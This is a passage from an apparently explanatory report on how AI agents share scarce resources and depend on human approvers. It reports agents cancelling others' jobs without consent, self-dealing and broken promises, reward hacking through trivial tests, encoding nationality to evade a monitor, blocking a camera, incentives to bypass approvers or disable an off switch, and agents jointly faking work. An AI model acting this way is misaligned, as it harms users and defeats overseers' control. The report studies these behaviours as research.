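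On the compute budget, many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once, compared with 10% and 25% in teams of 16. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on work they never finished, as in the example with five jobs.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank a colleague's job without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this interference usually finished work of greater total value than runs of the same scenario without it. A designer who measured only that total would reward the interference, even though some users lost their compute jobs to it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether agents had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's.

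In the merge queue, teams merged the more valuable change first in only 19% to 49% of pairs of changes, while the coordinator did so in 97% to 100%.

In the clinic, agents had trouble both sharing information and acting on it. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in a single call, GPT-5.6 Sol's team succeeded 92.8% of the time and its coordinator 96.8%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the coordinator still reached 92.6%, but the team fell to 56.9%. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team failed an urgent patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, yet nobody made the booking. Its agents often chose a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

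Messaging didn't always help in the clinic. Opus 5's team succeeded 81.0% of the time when its agents couldn't message each other and 69.5% when they could. The agents already shared patient notes and a calendar, which may have been enough.

A coordinator sees every request at once and serves all the users, while each agent in a team starts with one user's request and shares no goal with the others. Comparing the two therefore measures the combined effect of separate information and separate interests, rather than the effect of the number of agents alone. Companies that don't trust each other may be unable to agree on one coordinator, so it is useful to know what can improve a team.

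### A team leader, stated priorities and blocked orders

Paliskara and colleagues added a leader to the Claude teams sharing the compute budget. The leader was an extra agent with no jobs of its own, told to get the most value from the budget. In one version, only the leader could start, stop or change jobs, so the other agents had to go through it to get compute. In the other, it could only give advice.

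Teams with a leader outperformed leaderless teams at every size. Teams whose leader was also told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of 16. The advisory leader improved results too, so the benefit doesn't depend on exclusive control. Part of the benefit may come from the explicit instruction to rank jobs.

The merge queue results support this explanation. When the researchers told the agents the release manager's order of priority, and the leader began by dropping the least important change, teams of both models reached 97% of the best possible value. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they knew the order, while Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to drop the last change. These tests used only five runs per scenario, but they suggest that a designer should try publishing the priorities before appointing a leader.

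Instructions also worked well in the clinic. The researchers told every agent to insist on same-day appointments for urgent patients, to act on information from relatives and other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both models did better this way than with a coordinator.

The food orders and trip bookings directly test making access depend on coordination. In 94% to 99% of completed orders and bookings, someone had sent the user's specific request to the agent responsible. But the request was in that agent's context, the text the model can see when it acts, only 47% to 67% of the time. The agent had often placed the order before the message reached it. House rules against ordering early and overriding other users improved the Claude teams' results, but they remained well below the coordinator's.

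The researchers then had the platform refuse any order until the agent placing it had read all its waiting messages. They repeated runs in which the Claude teams had failed and measured how often the order now respected the request:

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until messages are read | 73.1% | 62.3% |
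| The same block, plus notes on items and acknowledgements from their owners | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The first row serves as a baseline, because many failed runs succeeded on a second attempt without any change. Compared with that baseline, blocking the order raised success by 28 points for Opus 5 and 32 points for Sonnet 5. Restricting orders to a leader had no clear effect, probably because a leader can also order before reading its messages. On the compute budget, by contrast, the teams had lacked a ranking, which a leader could supply.

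This joint condition requires only that the agent placing the order read what the others sent. It doesn't need their agreement, and the platform can check that it has read the messages. The condition's effect is limited because an agent can read a request and ignore it, and between a quarter and two-fifths of the repeated runs still failed under the block. In a real system, a steady stream of messages could also delay an order indefinitely, so the platform would need a cut-off time.

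### Fixed quotas and auctions

A designer can also prevent overuse by deciding in advance how much each agent may have. With a fixed quota of 10 units each, the agents can't empty the pool of 100, even if they are all greedy. The agents don't need to communicate, and the designer doesn't need to know their motives.

Fixed quotas hurt agents with large or urgent needs. If one agent needs 14 units this round and another needs only 6, the pool could supply both, but the first agent has to stop at its quota of 10. Quotas can also hurt everyone when jobs are worthless until finished, as with the five jobs that needed 12 units and received 10. Letting agents trade quotas would help in both cases, since one agent could buy what another doesn't need.

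Tomašev and colleagues propose an auction based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user's agent receives the same amount of a special currency and uses it to bid for computing power, data, tools or priority in a queue. They want the result to pass Dworkin's envy test, meaning that no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

For example, two agents with 100 credits each might bid for a fast computing slot and a dataset. The slot is worth 80 credits to agent A and 60 to agent B, and the dataset is worth 20 to A and 40 to B. If A buys the slot for 50 and B buys the dataset for 10, A has 50 credits left and B has 90. Including leftover credits, each ends up with a total value of 130. Each would get only 110 from the other's purchase and leftover credits, so neither envies the other. Both agents value the slot more than the dataset, but the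 dataset's lower price compensates B.

Users with equal budgets can still get unequal results. Tomašev and colleagues warn that more capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources, and they cite early evidence that stronger assistants negotiate better deals for their users. People who have no agent, or don't want one in the market, are left out unless the designer provides for them separately. A user whose work needs more compute than other people's also does badly, because the same number of credits buys a smaller part of what that user needs. The proposed auction hasn't been tested in an experiment, and it requires agents to know how much their users want each thing.

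In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task, and the winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step. Suppose an agent bids 3 and its step earns no reward. If the step is useful, the next agent might bid 5, giving the first a profit of 2. If the step isn't useful and the next bid is only 1, the first agent loses 2. An agent's wealth therefore depends on how useful its steps are to others. The payments also provide a form of credit assignment that doesn't require the designer to estimate what would have happened without each agent.

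### Shares that depend on past contributions

A designer can also base each agent's share on what it has put back into the pool. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues tested this with people in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024). In each round, a manager divided a pool of up to 200 units among four players. Players kept some of what they received as earnings and returned the rest, which grew by 40% before going back into the pool. If the manager handed out a full pool, the players had to return about 71% of it to refill it.

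The manager's basic rule gave player $i$

$$w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},$$

where $R$ is the size of the pool and $c_i$ is what the player returned in the previous round. Setting $w = 1$ gives everyone an equal share, and $w = 0$ makes shares proportional to contributions. The researchers tested both of these and an even mixture, each with 40 groups over 40 rounds.

Equal shares hurt the people who contributed. Each unit a player returned became 1.4 units in the pool, but only a quarter of that, 0.35, came back to the player. Most groups stopped contributing, and only 5% of games reached the last round with all four players still active, compared with 30% under the even mixture.

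This collapse is the closest experimental evidence on fixed quotas, but it doesn't show that they would fail for compute, because the players had to refill the pool themselves. A company's nightly compute allowance renews whether or not the agents contribute anything.

When shares were proportional, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, and so had nothing to return in any later round. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted to the end with at least one active player, but none ended with all four still active.

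The researchers then trained a neural network to divide the pool, using simulated players that imitated human behaviour. When they tested it on 40 new groups, players earned about 150% more in total than under proportional shares, with less inequality. About 65% of games lasted to the end, and in more than half of those, all four players were still active. The network punished people who didn't contribute, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was large.

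Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a simpler rule by setting $w = (R/200)^{22}$. When the pool is full, everyone gets an equal share. At 190 units about a third of the pool is shared equally, and at 180 about a tenth, with the rest depending on contributions. In a second experiment, this rule earned players about as much as the network did. In a third, a retrained network earned them somewhat more, but the simple rule gave more equal results. Players judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again.

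Under this rule, the biggest contributors give up part of their share whenever the pool is nearly full, but they gain because their partners can contribute again. The network learned from imitations of people, and AI agents may respond differently, so a designer would have to repeat the training with the agents that will use the pool.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the idea to many overlapping pools. Its simulation had 50 individuals in a network, each of which shared pools with its neighbours and tended to copy neighbours who did better. They followed a simple formula and weren't language models. Any individual whose resources fell too low could no longer contribute.

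The two simple rules failed much as they had with people. Equal shares drove cooperation and resources almost to zero. Proportional shares kept about half the individuals cooperating, but with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65, where 0 means everyone has the same and values near 1 mean a few have nearly everything. In networks with a few highly connected individuals, a trained allocator raised cooperation to nearly 100% and lowered the coefficient to about 0.3.

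All eight attempts to train such an allocator without examples to imitate failed. Seven of eight succeeded when the allocator first imitated hand-written rules, including one that mixed equal and proportional shares according to the state of the pool, an idea taken from Koster and colleagues. The simpler rule that Oin and colleagues derived for these networks protects individuals with few connections, gives those in the middle shares according to their contributions, and limits how much the most connected can accumulate, which removes some of the advantage they would have under proportional shares.

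An agent that needs compute to earn more compute could fall into the same trap. If its share depended only on the previous night's results, one failed job could leave it permanently without compute. A company with five agents and a budget of 100 units could instead guarantee each agent 10 units and divide the other 50 according to results. The most productive agents would get less than if the whole budget were divided in proportion to results, but an agent that did poorly one night could still run a small job the next.

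### Letting an agent decide who gets what

Agents can also choose one of their own to divide a scarce resource. In *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026), six agents lived in each simulated world for 25 days. They used energy each day and each time they called their model, and could earn more by solving up to three security puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. An agent that ran out of energy was permanently removed. The agents held elections in every world. In six worlds the winner decided who could attempt each puzzle, and in another six the system assigned the puzzles at random.

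Elected agents used their power to give themselves more of the work. Inequality, measured as the average of the Gini coefficients for puzzles and energy, was 0.085 higher when the winner had real authority. Most of the increase came from energy, while the number of puzzles each agent received became only slightly more unequal. The winners may have kept the puzzles that earned more energy. Agents also promised access to puzzles in exchange for votes, but kept only four of their ten promises.

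The agents without power did better in some respects under an elected allocator than under random assignment. The longest period an agent went without work averaged 4.2 days, compared with 5.7 under random assignment, and puzzles went unassigned on nearly three fewer days. These differences are rough estimates because there were only six worlds of each kind. To avoid the self-dealing, a designer could make the allocator an agent that has no work of its own, like the leader that Paliskara and colleagues added to their teams.

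## Making access depend on a human partner

In the software company's project, the engineer can control an agent's access to resources in three roles:

- Holder: the engineer has a tool or fact that the agent needs, such as the only phone that receives login codes.
- Approver: the engineer allows or blocks an action that the agent could otherwise carry out alone, such as starting a job.
- Source of reward: the engineer's opinion of the work decides the agent's training reward or pay.

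The agent's alternatives to cooperating depend on the human partner's role. If the agent needs a tool that only the engineer has, it must persuade the engineer to use it. If the agent lacks only approval, it already has the means to act and may try to bypass the approver. When the engineer supplies the reward, the agent can finish the work alone, but it gains only if the engineer rates the work highly.

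### When an agent gains by asking

Suppose an agent is considering deleting some files that look unused. With probability 0.6, deleting them is worth 10 to the engineer, and with probability 0.4, the files matter and deleting them is worth −10. The engineer knows which is true, but the agent doesn't. If the agent deletes the files without asking, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first and the engineer always answers correctly, it deletes the files only when they don't matter, and the average value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

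Real engineers make mistakes and take time to answer. Let $e$ be the probability that the engineer gives the wrong answer, whether the action is good or bad, and let $c$ be the cost of asking. Asking is then worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 - c = 6 - 10e - c.$$

This is more than 2 only if $10e + c < 4$. If there is no penalty for asking ($c = 0$), the engineer can be wrong almost 40% of the time and still be worth asking. If the penalty is 3 ($c = 3$), the error rate has to be below 10%.

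The threshold depends on how sure the agent is. If it thinks the action is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least 1/2, asking pays only if

$$10e + c < 10(1-p).$$

If asking takes no time or effort, an agent should ask the engineer only when the engineer is wrong less often than the agent would be if it went ahead. An agent that is 90% sure should ask only an engineer who is wrong less than 10% of the time, and an agent that is certain has no reason to ask. An overconfident agent will therefore ask too rarely, even if it wants exactly what the engineer wants.

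If a scheduler enforces the rule by blocking unapproved deletions, the agent's alternative to asking is worth 0 instead of 2, so it asks whenever $10e + c$ is below 6. When $10e + c$ is between 4 and 6, the agent asks only because it has to, and the engineer would be better off on average if it could delete without asking. A slow or careless approver can therefore give even a well-meaning agent a reason to look for a way to bypass the scheduler.

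*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a larger version of this example to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. In the game, the robot can act at once, wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out what happens when the person makes mistakes. Suppose the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Its gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

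$$\Delta = \sigma^2 s - |\mu|\,q,$$

where $s$ is how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with the action's value, on average, and $q$ is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, but only if the person's answers depend on whether the action is good. If they don't, $s$ is zero and waiting can't help. The researchers' example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

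In the researchers' simulations, making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justified strengthened its incentive to wait, but also lowered the value it produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from. A designer who keeps an agent unsure so that it will defer therefore ends up with a robot that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls "too inefficient to be useful".

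All of this assumes that the agent values what the person values. If the agent instead earns 10 for every deletion, good or bad, then acting alone earns it 10, while asking a perfect approver earns it at most 6. It loses at least 4 by asking, however good the engineer's judgement is. A scheduler that blocks unapproved deletions would make it ask, but the agent would then gain by misleading the engineer into approving bad ones.

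The off-switch game also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, get the information it needs, and then decide for itself.

Overman and Bayati (2025) study repeated decisions in *The Oversight Game*. They prove that, under certain conditions on both parties' payoffs, if an agent gains by acting alone more often, doing so cannot make the person worse off.

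### When the person holds some of the tools

An agent may be willing to work with a person and still do it badly. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this in customer service for a simulated telephone company. The agent could read and change customer accounts, but only the customer could operate the phone, for example to turn off airplane mode. A second language model, GPT-4.1, played the customer. Each of the 114 tasks combined two to nine faults, and the agent succeeded only if the service worked at the end.

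The researchers then let the agent operate the phone as well and gave it a written summary of the problem. Having to work through the customer lowered success by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini, compared with working alone. With the customer involved, the models solved about 34% and 42% of the tasks, respectively, and almost none that needed more than seven actions. The gap was smaller on long tasks because the models also struggled with those when working alone.

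The simulated customers wanted their phones fixed and did what the agent asked, so unwillingness can't explain the drop. Their mistakes explain only a little of it. The researchers checked 50 conversations and found three in which the customer had made success impossible. But the comparison combines the loss of control with a loss of information. The solo agent received a summary of the problem and of what would count as solving it, while the other agent had to find these out by talking to the customer.

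In another version, the agent had to guide the customer but received the complete list of steps for both of them. Success rates rose, particularly for o4-mini, so part of the difficulty in the normal version was working out what to do.

These models date from spring 2025, and newer ones are much better at such tasks. In Yang and Shi's experiment, a single Gemini 3 Flash agent succeeded in 91% of telephone tasks in which the customer also had tools. That leaves little room for a 25-point loss, but measuring the current loss would require a score for the same model working alone.

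The partner's skill also matters. The agents tended to do better when the simulated customer was an office administrator comfortable with phones than when it was a retired librarian overwhelmed by technology. When the customer had no assigned personality, the agents did no better than with the librarian, and sometimes worse. A designer who tests an agent only with patient, competent partners will overestimate how well it can get resources that depend on other people.

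### Measuring whether a team needs both partners

Researchers studied coordination with people before language-model agents existed, often in Overcooked, the kitchen simulation that Urgun and Gungor later used. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) found that agents trained with copies of themselves cooked very well with those copies. When paired with a model of human play, these agents did significantly worse than agents designed for that partner. A study with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

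*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) notes that the software came with five kitchens that required different amounts of coordination. In the "forced coordination" kitchen, the floor plan keeps each cook from reaching everything needed for a soup, so they have to pass ingredients across a counter to make one.

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, compared this kitchen with another called "counter circuit", where either cook can make a soup alone but passing onions across the middle is quicker. They counted how often one partner's action enabled a later action by the other, such as putting down an onion that the other then picked up. A handover counted as useful only if the object ended up in a finished soup and the partners weren't passing it back and forth.

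In the main study, 31 people played with agents that researchers had trained, by four different methods, to work with unfamiliar partners. These agents were built for the game and weren't language models. The table shows averages, with the optional kitchen first and the forced one second. An ignored offer is an object that the person put within reach and the agent didn't use:

| Training method | Score | Useful handovers | Offers ignored |
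|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 / 57 | 1.9 / 11.4 | 70% / 38% |
| MEP | 50 / 44 | 0.9 / 8.7 | 82% / 40% |
| HSP | 41 / 61 | 1.4 / 12.1 | 81% / 41% |
| FCP | 23 / 35 | 1.0 / 7.1 | 98% / 37% |

When cooperation was optional, teams rarely cooperated, and their scores were a poor measure of how much they did. The correlation between score and useful handovers was 0.19, compared with 0.81 in the kitchen where cooperation was required. A person can make up for an idle agent by doing most of the cooking, and the shared score then makes the agent look like a good teammate.

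The floor plan may explain the high correlation in the forced kitchen. Each method averaged about one useful handover for every five points there, which is the ratio to expect if each soup earned the usual 20 points and required passing three onions and a dish across the counter. In that case, the score and the number of handovers measure nearly the same thing. Forcing cooperation made the score a trustworthy sign that both partners had taken part, but it doesn't show that the agents became better partners.

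Some of the onions the agents ignored may not have been offers, since a person can put an onion on a counter just to free their hands. But Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a simple program that kept setting out onions in the optional kitchen, where these were clearly offers. The agents ignored between 76% and 100% of them.

The researchers then changed the training reward to

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + 0.3 \times r_{\text{teaming}},$$

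where $r_{\text{teaming}}$ measures useful handovers. With three of the training methods, agents made steadily more useful handovers as training went on, and their task scores stayed about the same. These results are preliminary training curves rather than another test with people. Rewarding handovers could also encourage unnecessary ones, because the measure excludes passing an onion in circles but not passing one that the agent could have carried more quickly itself. For a designer who wants the work done and doesn't mind by whom, equal scores with more handovers are no improvement. The gain would come from having an agent that responds when a person needs its help.

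### Training on approval of each step

When a person provides the reward, the designer has to decide what that person should judge. If an engineer waits until a project is finished and rates only the result, an agent trained on those ratings can learn to use its early steps to make the later rating more favourable.

Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then writes code that earns points for passing them. The overseer gives the tests 8 points if they are correct. Thorough tests are hard to pass, so the code earns 5 points on average. Easy tests are also correct, and the code earns 10. Ordinary training adds up the points for both steps, so it favors easy tests, which lead to a total of 18 points, over thorough tests, which lead to 13.

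Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training each step only on the points given for that step. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The training is short-sighted, but the overseer looks ahead and gives more approval to steps that seem likely to help later. Leaving out any discount for delay, ordinary training and MONA choose step $i$ to maximise

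$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j \geq i} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$, $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for step $i$, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval of it.

In the example, thorough and easy tests both earn 8 points under MONA, so the agent has no reason to switch to easy tests even though the overseer hasn't noticed the trick. If the overseer sees that the easy tests leave things out and gives them only 6, MONA favours thorough tests by 8 to 6, while ordinary training would still favour the easy ones by 16 to 13.

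Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- Coding: Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code, much as in the example. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured score was higher than under MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.
- Loans: the same model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, the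 model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.
- Camera: on a simple grid, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw this happen. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

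No person gave approval in any of these settings. Language models judged the tests and the loan summaries, and a formula supplied the approval in the camera game. The experiments therefore support the training method but don't test how well people would do the overseer's job.

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens later. In a variant of the loan setting, the researchers based their approval of each summary on how good a decision a fixed copy of the model then made from it. The model again learned to pass on nationality through its tone. An engineer who waits to see how a step turns out before approving it would recreate this problem.

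Tricks that need only one step also remain possible. In the coding setting, an agent could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, and MONA would discourage this only if the overseer noticed. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step the largest piece of work that the overseer can judge accurately. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

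MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn good plans whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so MONA would have trained the program not to play it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed the method for future agents whose plans people can't check. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because they expected monitoring to catch most cheating.

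Unlike an agent under an approval rule, an agent trained with MONA doesn't have to stop and ask once training is over, because the overseer's judgement has already shaped how it behaves. The overseer can also train a model to imitate their ratings, so a person doesn't have to rate every step.

### Delay, attention and routine approval

A deployed agent that has to ask for permission needs someone available to answer. If a task requires 30 approvals and each takes ten minutes to arrive, the agent waits five hours. Claude Code's default settings used to require approval for every file change and every command. Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026 that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

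Even when someone is available, their attention is limited. An engineer who supervises five agents that each send 20 requests an hour has 36 seconds for each request. The agents share the engineer's attention as a common pool, so each agent's requests leave less time for checking the others' work.

People who approve many requests may stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, puts the figure at 97%.

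A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests were probably safe and routine. A better test is to include dangerous requests and count how many the reviewers block. Hyrax, a software vendor, gives second-hand figures from such a test, in which human reviewers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

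Applying these rates to the file-deletion example shows how little such approval is worth. Suppose the engineer never blocks a good deletion but lets through 86.4% of the bad ones. Asking is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.864 \times 10 - c \approx 2.54 - c,$$

compared with 2 for acting alone. The agent should ask only if the delay costs less than about 0.54. Late in a session, when the engineer catches 5%, the limit is 0.2.

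The result is worse when mistakes do more harm. If a bad deletion is worth −100 instead of −10, acting alone is worth −34. Asking the same engineer is worth about −29, because most requests lead to a deletion. The agent should therefore leave the files alone and not propose the deletion. Even with no delay, asking would be worthwhile only if the engineer caught more than 85% of bad deletions. A designer who adds an approval step to justify giving an agent riskier permissions should first measure how many bad requests the approver stops.

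Anthropic responded by letting the model decide on most permissions while safeguards monitor its actions. This "auto mode" is now the default for several of its plans. Anthropic reports that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested, and that users in business plans who adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes for review. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the users chose the new mode, so they may have been more active to begin with. The 89% block rate also doesn't measure how often the classifier stops harmless commands, which matters because in the original example blocking a good deletion loses as much as allowing a bad one.

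Replacing the approver with a model removes most of the delay, but access no longer depends on a person. A designer who wants to keep the person involved can ask them less often and about bigger decisions. Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with the 3% of permission requests they didn't approve. The difference suggests that people read plans more carefully, though they may also have more reasons to change a plan than to block a command. Reviewing a plan also interrupts them once instead of dozens of times.

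Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent's later commands follow it. An agent can run routine commands without approval in a sandbox, which isolates its tools so that they can't cause serious damage. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability.

People can also supervise by interrupting the agent. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but step in more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This directs their attention where it seems most useful, but the agent keeps its access until someone notices a problem, so interruption is a poor safeguard against irreversible actions.

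### What Incentivized Symbiosis specifies

The experiments so far treat the person's time as a cost and rarely consider what the person gets for cooperating. Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I (2024), in *Incentivized Symbiosis*, propose rewarding both sides. The third author on that list is itself an AI agent. Their proposal has three main parts:

- Tokens, a kind of digital credit, pay agents for results such as checking data accurately, and pay people for supplying good data or feedback.
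- Credentials that holders can't sell or give away record that a person or agent is trustworthy or skilled. They unlock more valuable tasks or a say in how the system is run.
- Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, distribute the tokens. A blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, stores the transactions.

The credential comes closest to an access rule, but Chaffer and colleagues don't say how an agent earns it, who judges the agent's work or when the agent loses it. They also don't say how many tokens a contribution is worth, so readers can't calculate whether a person or an agent would gain by cooperating.

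The payments also don't make either side depend on the other. An agent can earn tokens for accurate data while a person earns tokens for feedback on something else. To make them depend on each other, a designer would have to add a rule, such as paying both only when the agent finishes a job and the person's corrections improved it. Someone would then have to judge the improvement, which raises the credit assignment problem again.

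The blockchain doesn't stop engineers from approving plans they haven't read. It can prove that an engineer approved a plan at a certain time, but not that the engineer read it. Permanently recording approvals of unread plans could even make the problem worse if the system awards credentials for them.

It is also unclear why tokens would motivate an agent. Chaffer and colleagues appeal to reinforcement learning, but tokens paid to a finished model don't change it unless someone uses them to train it further. In Belotti and colleagues' experiment, promises of money had no detectable effect on accuracy, so payment alone may not improve the work.

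Chaffer and colleagues present no experiment and write that the framework must be studied in real settings to learn whether it has any value to organisations. In a later summary under the same title, Chaffer (2025) states that it "does not offer technical mechanisms" and calls for pilot programmes.

Evidence on similar mechanisms is mixed. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, contracts produced far more cooperation than records of past behaviour did. But those games had no human players, and a credential that summarises a long record might work better than the record itself. A useful pilot would give some teams of people and agents only the tokens, some only the credentials and some neither, and compare the quality of their finished work. Counting transactions wouldn't be enough, because the system rewards participants for making them.

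## How agents game joint conditions, and what limits it

A joint condition has to refer to something the designer can observe, such as a signature, a completed log or a message to a partner. Agents can sometimes produce that evidence without doing the work. In the two-agent project, each agent gets 6 if both work, and working reduces an agent's payoff by 4. Suppose an agent can also fake its part, which reduces its payoff by 1.

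### When faking pays better than working

Let $q$ be the probability that the designer detects a fake and pays neither agent. If its partner works, an agent gets 2 by working and $6(1-q) - 1$ by faking. Faking is better if

$$6(1-q) - 1 > 2, \quad \text{so} \quad q < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the designer detects only one fake in five, two agents that both fake get 3.8 each on average, compared with 2 each for working. The designer pays out 9.6 on average and receives nothing.

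The joint condition also removes an agent's reason to object to its partner's faking. Under an equal split, a free rider takes half of what its partner produces, so the partner gains by exposing it. Under the joint condition, an agent that reports its partner's fake loses its own payment of 6, so the two share an interest in faking.

Detecting slightly more than half of all fakes may not be enough to prevent faking. If the partner is already faking, an agent that works spends 4 but goes unpaid whenever the designer detects the partner's fake. It gets $2 - 6q$ on average, which is 3 less than if it faked too. Both agents faking therefore remains an equilibrium until $q$ reaches 5/6, above which they would do better to stay idle. Between 1/2 and 5/6, the agents may settle on either honest work or faking together. If the designer can tell which agent faked, it can remove the faking equilibrium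 by paying the honest agent anyway, because working then earns 2 whatever the partner does.

The designer can also fine each agent an amount $F$ on top of withholding its payment. Faking no longer beats honest work if

$$q(6+F) \geq 3.$$

This is the deterrence rule from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, with a gain of 3 from faking and a loss of $6+F$ on detection, where $F$ is the fine. A fine of 24 credits lowers the detection rate needed to deter faking to one in ten, provided the agents have 24 credits to lose.

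### Empty coordination

Agents can appear to coordinate without achieving anything by it. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes how a reward can encourage this. The developers trained one model, the orchestrator, to decide whether to do a task alone or divide it among sub-agents working in parallel. During such training, an orchestrator can get stuck doing everything alone, so they added a reward for creating sub-agents. An orchestrator can earn that reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully, which the report calls "spurious parallelism".

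To discourage this, the developers also rewarded subtasks that the sub-agents completed. The total reward was

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}},$$

where $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating sub-agents, $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks and $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result. An orchestrator might still hand out trivial subtasks, but the developers reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, so by the end only the final result counted. Withdrawing a bonus doesn't always end a habit, as Cahyono's pairs showed when they kept approving each other's work. Here, though, training continued while the bonuses shrank, which gave the model a chance to unlearn behaviour that didn't improve results.

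The developers also limited how long a task could take, using a count of "critical steps":

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right).$$

In each stage, the count is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose a task takes 12 steps. If the orchestrator spends one step dividing it equally among three sub-agents, the count is 1 + 4 = 5. If it spends one step giving the whole task to one sub-agent and creating nine others that do almost nothing, the count is 1 + 12 = 13, the same as it would be without the nine.

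The agent isn't penalized for idle sub-agents either. Adding nine of them to the first plan would leave the count at 5, although each would use some compute. If the agents share a compute budget, the designer would also have to limit the total number of steps.

On broad search tasks, the trained system worked up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its score for finding the right items was 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for the single agent. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much each remedy contributed.

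Other results confirm that the amount of parallel work is a poor basis for rewards. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that on randomly chosen tasks, parallel sub-agents multiplied the cost several times and raised the final score only slightly. A single agent could get part of that gain by checking its own work or starting again with a fresh context.

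A designer can avoid the problem by not rewarding coordination itself. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains the main agent and its sub-agents on the final result alone and divides the credit according to what each sub-agent's report contributed. It measures the time saved but doesn't reward it. A coordination bonus is still useful when agents would otherwise never try working together. In that case, the designer should at least phase the bonus out and avoid rewarding the same act twice, as the information-sharing experiment did with repeat transfers.

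### Collusion

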